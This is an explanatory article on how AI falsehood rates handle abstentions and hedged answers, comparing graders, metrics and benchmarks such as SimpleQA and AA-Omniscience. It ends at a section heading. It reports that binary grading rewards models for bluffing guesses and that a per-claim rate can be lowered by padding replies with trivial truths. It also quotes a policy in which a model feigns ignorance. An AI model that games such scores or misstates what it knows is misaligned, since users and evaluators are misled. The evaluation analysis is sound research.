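# Scoring abstentions and hedged statements in AI falsehood rates

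## What a falsehood rate measures and why silence and hedging complicate it

A falsehood rate is the number of false statements an AI system makes divided by some total, such as the number of questions it received. If 30 out of 100 replies state something false, the rate is 30% per question. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to users. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, so many papers report a "hallucination rate" where others would refer to errors or falsehoods.

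Counting falsehoods is complicated because a system can decline to answer or express doubt about the answer it gives. Whoever computes the rate must decide how to count those replies, and the published figure depends on that decision.

### The test, the grader and the uses of the number

The simplest factual tests consist of short questions with one settled answer. One example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to specify "which city". A second annotator then answered each question independently,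 and the question stayed in the test only if the two answers matched. Evaluators can then compare replies with the agreed answer.

To run such a test, an evaluator sends each question to the model. A grader then labels the model's reply by comparing it with the reference answer. The grader may be a person, a simple program that looks for matching text, or another language model, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". A language model handles misspelt names and answers buried in a sentence better than a simple program does, but it makes mistakes of its own. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check language-model judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

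Short questions leave out most of what people use chatbots for. A long reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also writes accurate long ones. It is also harder to choose which total to divide by when replies are long. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) lists falsehoods per claim, per word, per question and per conversation as candidates. Each can distort the rate in a different way. For instance, if the total is the number of claims, a developer can lower the rate by having the system add many obviously true ones.

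Evans and colleagues, who want truthfulness standards for AI, give three uses for a falsehood rate. Developers can train a system against it, a certifying body can test a system before release and approve it only if it does well enough, and an adjudicator can decide after release whether a system that someone has complained about fell short. The measure can also help people choose between models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 6,000 questions across 42 topics, intended partly for people who need a model for work in a particular field.

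These users don't all need the same thing from the figure. A certifier may care mostly about how often the public will encounter a falsehood. A law firm choosing a research assistant cares about that too, but has little use for a system that declines nine questions in ten, even if it is rarely wrong. The International Network's guide notes that, in general, an evaluation's purpose shapes how evaluators score and report the results. This matters most for silence and hedging, because a system that abstains or hedges a lot can be rarely wrong without often being helpful.

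### One question, four replies

As an invented example, suppose a user asks a system what year the public library in Port Ellery opened, and the reference answer is 1911. The system might give any of these four responses.

| Reply | Year put forward | Doubt expressed | Place in a true-or-false count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911." | 1911 | No | True |
| "1926." | 1926 | No | False |
| "I don't know." | None | Not about any particular year | None |
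| "Possibly 1926." | 1926 | Yes | Depends on the reading |

The grader can easily score the unhedged dates. "I don't know" is harder to score because it makes no claim about the library that could match or contradict the reference answer, 1911. It does make a kind of claim about the system. Evans and colleagues call such statements self-regarding and point out that, without reliable tools for inspecting a system's internals, an evaluator has only indirect evidence of whether they are true. A factual test like SimpleQA doesn't try to judge them, because it has no reference answer for what the system knows.

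"Possibly 1926" is hard to score for a different reason: it can be read in two ways. If it is a claim about when the library opened, it is wrong by fifteen years. But it could also mean only that 1926 is plausible given the information the system has, which might be accurate. A grader with only two categories has to choose between these readings, and the system's wording doesn't settle which is right.

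Five terms cover the ground between these replies.

An **attempt** is a reply that commits to an answer, right or wrong. "1926" is an attempt even if the system picked the year at random. The grader instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) explicitly count a random guess as an attempt.

An **abstention** is a reply that commits to no answer, such as "I don't know". Some researchers use a much broader definition. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. It also allows for partial abstention, where a reply disclaims knowledge and then gives a guess anyway. The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also looks for high uncertainty and for replies that point out a problem in the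 question. The broad definition suits a study of caution in general, but in a count of falsehoods it can make "possibly 1926" an abstention by definition, so nobody has to decide whether 1926 was false.

A **hedge** is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "possibly", "probably" or "I think". The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, separates hedges from abstentions by whether the system has a leading guess. It recommends "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the system has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when the system has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. So "I'm not sure" on its own is an abstention, while "I'm not sure, but I think 1926" is a hedged attempt.

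**Coverage** is the share of questions a system attempts, so a system that attempts 70 of 100 questions has 70% coverage. Jackson and colleagues call this the attempt rate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "coverage" in its image test to mean whether a reply includes the essential facts.

When coverage is below 100%, a falsehood rate also means little without a stated denominator. Suppose the system with 70% coverage gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Its falsehood rate is 30% of all questions but about 43% of attempts. Jackson and colleagues define their hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the system did not get fully right. If no answers are partly correct, the same system's hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

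**Calibration** is agreement between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right. In Wei and colleagues' example, three quarters of the answers to which a perfectly calibrated model assigns 75% confidence are correct. They measure calibration in two ways. One is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. The other is to ask the same question 100 times and check whether more frequent answers are more often correct, on the assumption that frequency reflects confidence. Calibration is separate from knowledge. A system that assigns 20% confidence to every library date it gives, and is right about one in five, is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong. It still has the information it needs to hedge honestly or abstain.

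### Not knowing and declining

Chatbots decline some questions because they don't know the answer, and others that they could answer because their developers have trained them not to help with certain things. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, call these knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, and note that the replies look much alike on the surface. To study the difference, they built matched pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt can ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, so there is nothing to know, while the other asks for a real person's private number, which the system should withhold whether or not it has it.

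Wen and colleagues add that the question itself may have no answer, a reason that fits neither kind. It may be ambiguous or concern something nobody could know. If Port Ellery never had a public library, the right response is to say so, and a system that does shows knowledge rather than ignorance. Tests like SimpleQA try to exclude such questions, but Wei and colleagues found a few that didn't specify, for example, whether a distance between cities was by road or by air.

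Graders often give different kinds of non-answer the same label. Jackson and colleagues instruct their grader to use one label for unattempted questions, whether the model refuses or says it does not know. The corresponding label in *Cortex* (2026) also covers replies too vague to make a factual claim. The International Network's guide, by contrast, uses "refusals" only for cases where safeguards stop the model from answering. The "refusal rates" in two reports may therefore measure different things.

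Whether a system says "I don't know" or refuses because of a policy makes little difference to the count of falsehoods, since neither response states anything false about the subject of the question. The difference matters a good deal when judging whether the system can recognise the limits of its knowledge. An "I don't know" on a question it would have got wrong is evidence that it can, but a policy refusal is not. A system with strict rules about medical questions could therefore seem aware of its own ignorance on a medical test when it had only followed its rules. This confusion is probably small on a test made of library dates and award winners. The International Network's guide asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on during a test, which at least helps readers see when refusals might be mistaken for awareness of ignorance.

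Wording alone can't always separate an abstention from a falsehood. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should respond as if it did not know when even a refusal would reveal confidential or hazardous information. In one of the Spec's examples, a user tries to get the assistant to confirm that certain chemicals make a weapon, and the approved reply is that it is not aware of any such use. OpenAI expects these prompts to be extremely rare in normal use. A grader would reasonably count such a reply as an abstention, even though its claim about what the system knows may be untrue.

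### The two decisions

Anyone who wants a falsehood rate has to decide what an abstention counts as. Evans and colleagues define a fully truthful system by a simple implication:

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,\big(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\big)$$

In words, every statement the system makes is true. A system that never states anything satisfies this completely, so the paper pairs truthfulness with a second aim, that the system should also be willing to state true things when asked. A falsehood rate measures only the first aim. If abstentions count as successes, a system that never answers gets a perfect score. If they count as failures, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so the system might as well guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes this criticism. Leaving abstentions out of the total avoids both problems, but the system is then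 judged only on the questions it chose to answer.

Scorers must also decide how to count a hedged false claim. Evans and colleagues hold that noting uncertainty makes a falsehood much less severe. That seems right, but a simple count doesn't record severity, so a false "possibly 1926" adds either one to the tally or nothing. The Model Spec uses a finer scale, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Many people would accept that order, but it doesn't specify how far apart the steps are, so a hedged error could be nearly as bad as a confident one or barely worse than silence. To turn the ranking into a number, someone has to choose how much "possibly" reduces the penalty for a false claim, and whether "probably" should reduce it less.

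## How a grader decides that a reply is an abstention

A grader has to identify abstentions before anyone can count them. A bare "I don't know" is easy to label, but replies that decline and then guess, give only part of what the user asked for, or stop mid-sentence are harder, and researchers have written different rules for them.

### The three SimpleQA grades

The SimpleQA grader, a ChatGPT model, gives each reply one of three grades. Wei and colleagues explain the grades using the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's 2022 football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

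A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and nothing in it contradicts that answer. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", that name alone is correct, and so is a sentence that adds the minutes in which he scored. A reply is incorrect if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, so "Virgil van Dijk" and "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" are both incorrect. A reply is graded "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. Examples include "I don't know" and advice to browse the internet.

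"Not attempted" is a leftover category. A reply falls into it if it neither names the scorer nor says anything that conflicts with the right name, even if the model doesn't admit ignorance.

To check the grader, Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each category and disagreed with it on two of the 300, though they did not formally study its accuracy. This is a good result, but it is probably better evidence about ordinary replies than about borderline ones, since most replies to a question like this will be a name or a plain refusal.

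### Partial answers, rival answers and guesses

The full instructions to the SimpleQA grader include worked examples, many about the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. The reply "Malia." counts as incorrect, while a reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted, even though neither contains a false name. The stated reason for the incorrect grade is that a statement in the reply contradicts the reference answer. That doesn't fit this example well, although one could argue that a bare "Malia." implies that it is the whole answer.

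Other graders treat all incomplete answers as wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared several ways of grading short answers, including a language-model judge with two possible scores that was prompted to give zero to both partly correct answers and refusals. Their human annotators could mark abstentions separately, but their guide classed an answer as incorrect if it lacked a required part. The reply that names Malia and admits doubt about her sister would therefore be a non-attempt on SimpleQA but an error for these annotators. For a falsehood rate, the SimpleQA treatment seems better because the reply states nothing false. Feng and colleagues were measuring whether answers were correct, so the missing part mattered for their purpose.

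On SimpleQA, a reply that lists several candidate answers, such as three possible pairs of names, is incorrect even if one of them is right. This stops a model from scoring by listing every plausible answer, but people can be more forgiving. In the sample that Feng and colleagues labelled, annotators accepted about 69% of the answers that the automatic grader had classified as offering several candidates, though such answers made up only about 2% of the total.

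If a model says "I don't know, but my guess is Malia and Sasha", the SimpleQA grader should grade the guess and ignore the disclaimer, because its instructions allow hedging and guessing in a correct answer. An evaluator who searches replies for the words "I don't know" would record an abstention instead.

When a reply declines a question and then adds a remark, the grade can depend entirely on whether the remark is false. In one SimpleQA example, the model says that it can't answer without searching the web, but that Obama has two children. This reply is graded "not attempted". In another, the model says that it doesn't know the names, but that Obama has three children. This reply is graded "incorrect" because the remark is false. A count of falsehoods should include that remark, but anyone who then calculates coverage by adding the correct and incorrect replies will include a question that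 the model declined.

Vague numbers have the same problem. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are graded as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. By the same rule, "more than 200k" would be incorrect. A vague reply therefore counts as an abstention if it is true and an error if it is false, so the grader has to check the reply against the reference answer before deciding whether the model attempted the question.

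### Declared and undeclared abstentions

How often this matters depends on the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured it in four small open models, using 12 checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Each checkpoint received 1,000 short questions and was told to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. The main grader, the language model Qwen3-30B, followed a version of the SimpleQA instructions. Moon compared its labels with those of a simple program that recorded an abstention whenever a reply's first sentence contained one of ten expressions, such as "I don't know", "not sure", "abstain" or "unknown".

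On average, 12.7% of replies were declared abstentions, meaning that the first sentence contained one of the expressions and the language model classified the reply as making no attempt to answer. Another 7.7% were undeclared abstentions, which the language model classified the same way but whose first sentence contained none of the expressions. The program therefore missed more than a third of the abstentions that the language model counted. In the final version of Tulu 3, one of the four models, declared abstentions made up 0.1% of replies and undeclared ones 5.1%, so an evaluator using only the program would report that Tulu 3 almost never abstains.

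The program also makes the opposite mistake of counting attempts as abstentions. In 1.6% of replies, it recorded an abstention where the language model recorded an attempt. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1926" would produce this disagreement. The program would also record an abstention if the correct answer were the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, because the answer contains the word "unknown".

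These differences are large enough to change a model's results. For the final version of OLMo 3, another of the four, the language model and the program labeled 207 of the 1,000 replies differently. Coverage was 29.8% by the language model's labels and 37.7% by the program's. Moon scored both sets of labels against the same stored answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error. The average score was −0.27 with the language model's labels and −0.54 with the program's. The program counted 143 replies as attempts that the language model had labeled as abstentions. When Moon's instructions forced OLMo 3 to answer those 143 questions, it was right only 18% of the time.

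The widest gap came from RL-Zero General, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length before answering. The language model grader coded 20% of RL-Zero General's replies as abstentions, while the program coded 1%. The replies never marked where the reasoning ended, so the language model had to grade the whole transcript. An abstention may come long after the first sentence of such a transcript, which could explain part of the gap, but Moon did not resolve this.

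An evaluator can remove most of this ambiguity by telling the model exactly how to abstain. When Moon added a line asking for either the answer alone or "I abstain", the two methods disagreed about abstention in only 0.4% of replies. But the same line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, so it also changed the behaviour being studied.

### Empty and unfinished replies

Sometimes a model returns nothing or reaches the evaluator's length limit before answering. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) required models to abstain with exactly "IDK" and counted empty or cut-off replies as errors. They made an exception for systems in which a separate filter decides whether to release a candidate answer. The filter rejects an unusable candidate and the user sees "IDK", so the same broken output counts as an abstention. This is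 reasonable if the aim is to score what the user sees, but a comparison between filtered and unfiltered systems then partly measures how each handles broken output.

Moon treated reasoning models more leniently, coding a reply as an abstention if the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. These unfinished replies made up 17 of the 35 abstentions by OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model that received 100 of the questions. On the same scale of 1, 0 and −3, the model's average score was −0.43. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have lowered it to −0.94.

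A half-trained version of SmolLM3 hit the length limit on 99% of questions, and the grader marked most of the cut-off replies as not attempted. The model averaged +0.16, better than a system that declines everything, while the version from the next training stage scored −1.08. Moon attributes the positive score to the cut-off replies, not to any skill at abstaining.

A blank reply asserts nothing, so counting it as an error in a falsehood rate is hard to justify. Counting it as an abstention gives the model credit for caution when it may only have reached its length limit before answering. It would be better to report blank replies as a separate category.

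### How well graders agree

Moon's study also checks its graders more thoroughly than SimpleQA does. On about 3,300 replies, a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the main grader about whether a reply was an abstention 97.5% of the time. When both classified a reply as an attempt, they agreed about its correctness 98.2% of the time. The program agreed with the main grader 93.8% and 92.9% of the time on the same two judgments. Because both language models had the same instructions, their agreement shows only that they apply the SimpleQA rules in much the same way, not that the rules correctly separate abstentions from attempts.

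Comparing a grader's decisions with human labels is a better test. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model or grader each label would be compared with, and a Claude model labelled them separately. The two agreed on 97.3%, and Moon then settled the eight disagreements, so the final labels are not purely human.

| Grader | Agreement on 240 random replies | Agreement on 60 disputed replies |
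|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (main grader) | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| First-sentence program | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The disputed replies were those that the main grader and the program had labeled differently. The program's low scores come from both its crude matching of answers and its search for abstentions, but they are a strong reason not to rely on it alone when models answer in their own words.

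People disagree about hard cases too. Feng and colleagues had two annotators label 400 answers as correct, incorrect, abstaining or impossible to determine. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.85 on randomly drawn answers but only 0.50 on answers where automatic graders had disagreed. A third person had to settle 44 of the 400.

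### Asking first what the reply commits to

FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues propose, judges whether a reply attempts an answer separately from whether the answer is right. A language model fills in a form in a fixed order, first recording whether the reply commits to no answer, several candidates, or one answer. A reply that expresses doubt and then answers counts as one answer. If there is one answer, the model then compares it with the reference list. If they don't match, the model consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia, which another step has prepared from the question alone. It may use its own knowledge if the note doesn't settle the matter. It also checks for false statements about what the question asks. A program then converts the entries into a score between 0 and 1.

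Here is how three sets of written rules would classify some replies about the invented Port Ellery library, which opened in 1911.

| Reply | SimpleQA | Moon's program | First entry in FactForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but my guess is 1926." | Incorrect | Abstention | One answer |
| "Either 1911 or 1926." | Incorrect | Correct | Several candidates |
| "Some time in the early 1900s." | Not attempted | Incorrect | One answer |
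| "The town archive could tell you." | Not attempted | Incorrect | No answer |

FactForm's first entry comes closest to recording whether a reply is an attempt, and a grader can fill it in without knowing the right date. The final score is less useful for counting falsehoods because "no answer" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so an evaluator would need to keep the entries and report them separately. The form also checks for false statements only when a reply commits to one answer. If a reply said that Obama has three children but declined to name them, the form would miss the falsehood.

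On 998 new answers, FactForm had a balanced error (the average of its error rates on correct and incorrect answers) of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight older methods. Much of that gain came from recognising correct answers that the reference list omitted. The test contained few abstentions, so it is weak evidence about how well FactForm recognises them.

### What to settle before grading

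An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can choose ones that make a system look better. Feng and colleagues fixed their prompt, scores and code before the final test. Moon adopted the first-sentence rule after fixing the main design but before grading any replies, and logged the change.

A protocol needs a rule, preferably with an example, for incomplete answers, competing answers, vague answers, and guesses that follow a disclaimer. It also has to handle replies that fit two categories. If the count should include every false statement, the simplest solution is to give each reply two labels, one for whether it commits to an answer and one for whether it contains a false statement. For models that reason before answering, the protocol should specify whether the grader reads the reasoning or only the final answer. It should also state the length limit, since a tighter limit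 can produce more replies that look like abstentions.

The grader may also decline to judge. GPT-6.1 Terra, which Feng and colleagues used as a second judge, declined to score 8% to 13% of answers under the simpler prompts, but only 0.1% with FactForm. In their earlier experiments, 79% to 89% of the answers that graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. Counting these answers as abstentions or errors would understate how many questions the system answered correctly, so the protocol should specify who scores them.

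Human checks should include many borderline replies and report them separately. In a later check by Moon, half of the 100 replies were deliberately chosen hard cases, and the main grader agreed with the final labels on 89%.

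## Counting "I don't know" as success, failure or neither

Once a grader has labelled every reply, an evaluator has three counts: *c* correct answers, *w* wrong answers and *a* abstentions. Researchers turn these counts into at least four rates. In the table below, a "miss" is either a wrong answer or an abstention.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question | $w/(c+w+a)$ | Share of all questions that got a wrong answer |
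| Wrong per attempt | $w/(c+w)$ | Share of the system's answers that were wrong |
| Wrong per miss | $w/(w+a)$ | Share of misses that were wrong answers |
| Miss rate | $(w+a)/(c+w+a)$ | Share of all questions the system did not get right |

OpenAI's published comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA shows how much the choice of how to count abstentions matters. One model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstains on about half the questions, while the older o4-mini almost never abstains.

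| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 22 / 26 / 52 | 24 / 75 / 1 |
| Wrong per question | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong per attempt | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong per miss | 33% | 99% |
| Miss rate | 78% | 76% |

The cautious model looks far better on three of the rates and slightly worse on the miss rate. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gets two more right and 49 more wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy (100% minus the miss rate) would put o4-mini first.

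The rates treat abstentions differently. Wrong per question counts an abstention as a success, because the rate stays the same if a system abstains on a question it would have got right. The miss rate counts it as a failure, and wrong per attempt ignores it. Wrong per miss, like wrong per question, counts it as a success, but it leaves out the questions the system got right, which has some strange effects.

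### Abstention as a success

The argument for counting "I don't know" as a success is that it tells the user nothing false about the subject. Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which only requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also requires it to be informative and open about the limits of its knowledge. The narrow standard almost always allows a system to stay silent. They prefer this standard because the broad one is too vague for developers to know what it requires or for anyone else to recognise a breach.

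A system that says nothing trivially meets the standard of avoiding false statements, which Evans and colleagues compare to soundness in logic. A sound system proves only true statements, while a complete one can prove every true statement, so a system that proves nothing is still sound. The number of wrong answers per question asked measures something like soundness, so it needs to be reported with a second figure.

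*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful even if the model could have given the right answer. It also scores whether each answer is informative, meaning potentially relevant to the question.

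The best model tested in TruthfulQA, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. This means 37% of its answers were truthful but uninformative. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%, so only 7% of the human's answers were truthful but uninformative.

Lin and colleagues also found that changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were truthful, but not on how often they were both truthful and informative. This suggests that the better prompts mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones. That may still be an improvement, since users heard fewer falsehoods, but the truthfulness score alone would not show that they learned little more.

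Larger models were also generally less truthful and more informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Ranking by truthfulness alone would put the small model ahead, partly because it didn't really answer the question.

Informativeness isn't much use alone either, because a false answer can be informative in this sense. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) used the same test, and its rater instructions give "They grow" as an example of an informative but untruthful answer and "I have no comment" as an example of a truthful but uninformative one. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative is the useful figure.

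TruthfulQA's pairing of two measures is still sensible, but the benchmark is no longer a good way to rank models. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of hallucination tests, reports that TruthfulQA's questions have ended up in training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong.

### Abstention as a failure

A user who asks when the Port Ellery library opened and is told "I don't know" has not got an answer. The miss rate counts this, and in some tests the case for counting it is quite strong. For one of their tests, Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume most models have trained on. They call an abstention a "false refusal", since the answer should have been in the training data, and report how often each model makes one.

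The miss rate is a poor measure of how often a model gives false answers. For gpt-5-thinking-mini it is 78%, three times the 26% of questions that the model answered wrongly.

Errors and abstentions also affect the user differently. Someone who hears "I don't know" can ask the town archive, while someone who hears a wrong answer of "1926" may put it on a plaque. OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions, which seems right for most factual questions. How much worse depends on the use, and evaluators have to settle it by choosing an error penalty. One exception is a brainstorming tool whose user checks every suggestion and loses little from a bad one. For most purposes, it is clearer to report the miss rate as a measure of usefulness, separately from any count of falsehoods.

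### Leaving abstentions out

Wrong per attempt is the most relevant rate for someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers a SimpleQA question, it is wrong 54% of the time. Its wrong-per-question rate is only 26% because that rate also counts the questions it didn't answer, which were about half of the total.

Comparing systems is harder. The table shows three of the models that Bang and colleagues tested on their Wikipedia questions. They reported the first three rows, and the last two are calculated from those. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B are small and very large versions of the same Meta model.

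| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 4% | 83% | 57% |
| Correct | 53% | 9% | 32% |
| Wrong per attempt | 45% | 48% | 27% |
| Wrong per question | 43% | 8% | 12% |
| Wrong per miss | 91% | 9% | 17% |

GPT-4o is wrong slightly less often than the small Llama when it answers, but it gives about five times as many wrong answers across all questions. The ranking of the two Llama models also depends on the measure. The large one is wrong much less often when it answers, but the small one gives fewer wrong answers overall because it attempts only 17% of the questions. These models are old, but the arithmetic would be the same for new ones.

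Comparing systems by wrong answers per attempt can be unfair, because a system can improve its score by choosing which questions to answer, though not just by answering fewer. Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models abstained more on obscure topics, so the questions they attempted were probably easier on average than those GPT-4o attempted.

Error rates can be misleading when abstentions count as neither success nor failure. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. System A attempts all of them and gets 5 easy questions and 35 hard ones wrong, so it is wrong on 40% of its attempts. System B attempts only the easy questions and gets 10 wrong, or 20%. B's error rate is half of A's, even though B made twice as many errors on the questions both systems attempted.

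An evaluator can check for this by also comparing the systems on the questions that both attempted. That removes the difference in difficulty, but it may leave few questions, and it gives B no credit for recognising that it couldn't answer the hard ones. If the aim is to compare knowledge, a separate run that requires an answer to every question would be better.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

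AA-Omniscience, the test from Jackson and colleagues, is a prominent source of published hallucination rates. Its instructions tell the model to say so if it doesn't know, because this is better than a wrong answer. A grader then labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *p* for the number of partly correct answers, the two main measures are:

$$\text{Net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-w}{c+p+w+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{p+w+a}$$

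The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a correct one, and an abstention adds nothing. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of misses, which include partly correct answers.

The grader is lenient towards a model that disclaims knowledge and then guesses. Its instructions include an example question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the example reply, the model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the grader must label the reply "not attempted". The label would presumably be the same if neither name were right, so a false suggestion can go uncounted if the model first says it doesn't know.

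The first results, in November 2025, show why the test has more than one measure. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5 about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, though its accuracy was only 36%. Jackson and colleagues announced that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A system that abstained on everything would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

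Models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind the test, relaunched it in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it than on the old one because the questions are harder. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A model that always abstained would still score 0, now far behind the leaders.

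The other two measures produce different rankings. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly, which is roughly 69% of the 32% it didn't get right. Carbon's hallucination rate is only 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. Carbon therefore has a higher net score than Fable 5.1 despite giving fewer correct answers.

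Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, although a very small model ranked first in an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking. Argon isn't in the top three on net score. If it had got half the questions right, a 4% hallucination rate would mean about two wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about 48, level with Opus 5.5. So it probably got fewer than half right and abstained on most of the rest.

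### An odd property of the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate can differ enormously between two systems that give almost the same number of wrong answers. Consider these invented results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 90 / 9 / 1 | 20 / 8 / 72 |
| Wrong per question | 9% | 8% |
| Wrong per attempt | 9% | 29% |
| Wrong per miss | 90% | 10% |

Most people would prefer A, which answers far more questions and is more often right when it answers. Its hallucination rate is nine times higher because it has only ten misses, and nine of them are wrong answers.

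The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, for a hallucination rate of 25%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate doubles to 50%, even though it makes no new errors.

There is a reasonable case for using the rate anyway. Artificial Analysis describes it as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. A tendency to bluff in those cases could be important even if the model rarely lacks an answer. Someone planning to use a model on much harder questions than the test contains might want to know how it behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

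I don't think the rate isolates that habit very well, though. <br>

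## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests of language models use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues made this argument in September 2025, in the research paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination. They also argue that binary grading helps explain why language models still state so many falsehoods, which is much harder to establish.

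### The proof

In an example from OpenAI's post, a model is asked for a person's birthday that it has no information about. Guessing 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while answering "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about 10 correct answers and 3,640 false ones. A model that always abstains gives no correct answers and no false ones, so a ranking by accuracy places it below the model that guesses.

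Kalai and colleagues state the general result as Observation 1. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the possible replies to a question and $\mathcal{A}$ the abstentions among them. A binary grader $g$ gives every reply 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one other reply 1. The model doesn't know which reply that is, but it has some beliefs about it, written $\rho$. Whatever those beliefs are, no abstention is among the replies with the highest expected score:

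$$\mathcal{A}\cap\underset{r\in\mathcal{R}}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\rho}[g(r)]=\emptyset$$

Some answer on the finite list of possible answers must score 1, so the answers' probabilities of being right add up to at least 1, and at least one answer has a probability above zero. Guessing that answer therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0.

The incentive to guess doesn't depend on how the model works. A model that can search the web faces the same incentive whenever its search fails. The proof assumes that some answer can earn the point. If none could, a guess and "I don't know" would both score zero, so abstaining still wouldn't score higher.

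Kalai and colleagues also compare two models that have the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is unsure, and Model B always guesses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both can answer 60 of 100 questions and that B guesses correctly on 4 of the other 40. B ranks higher, with a score of 64 to A's 60, even though it gives 36 false answers and A gives none.

### Ten popular benchmarks

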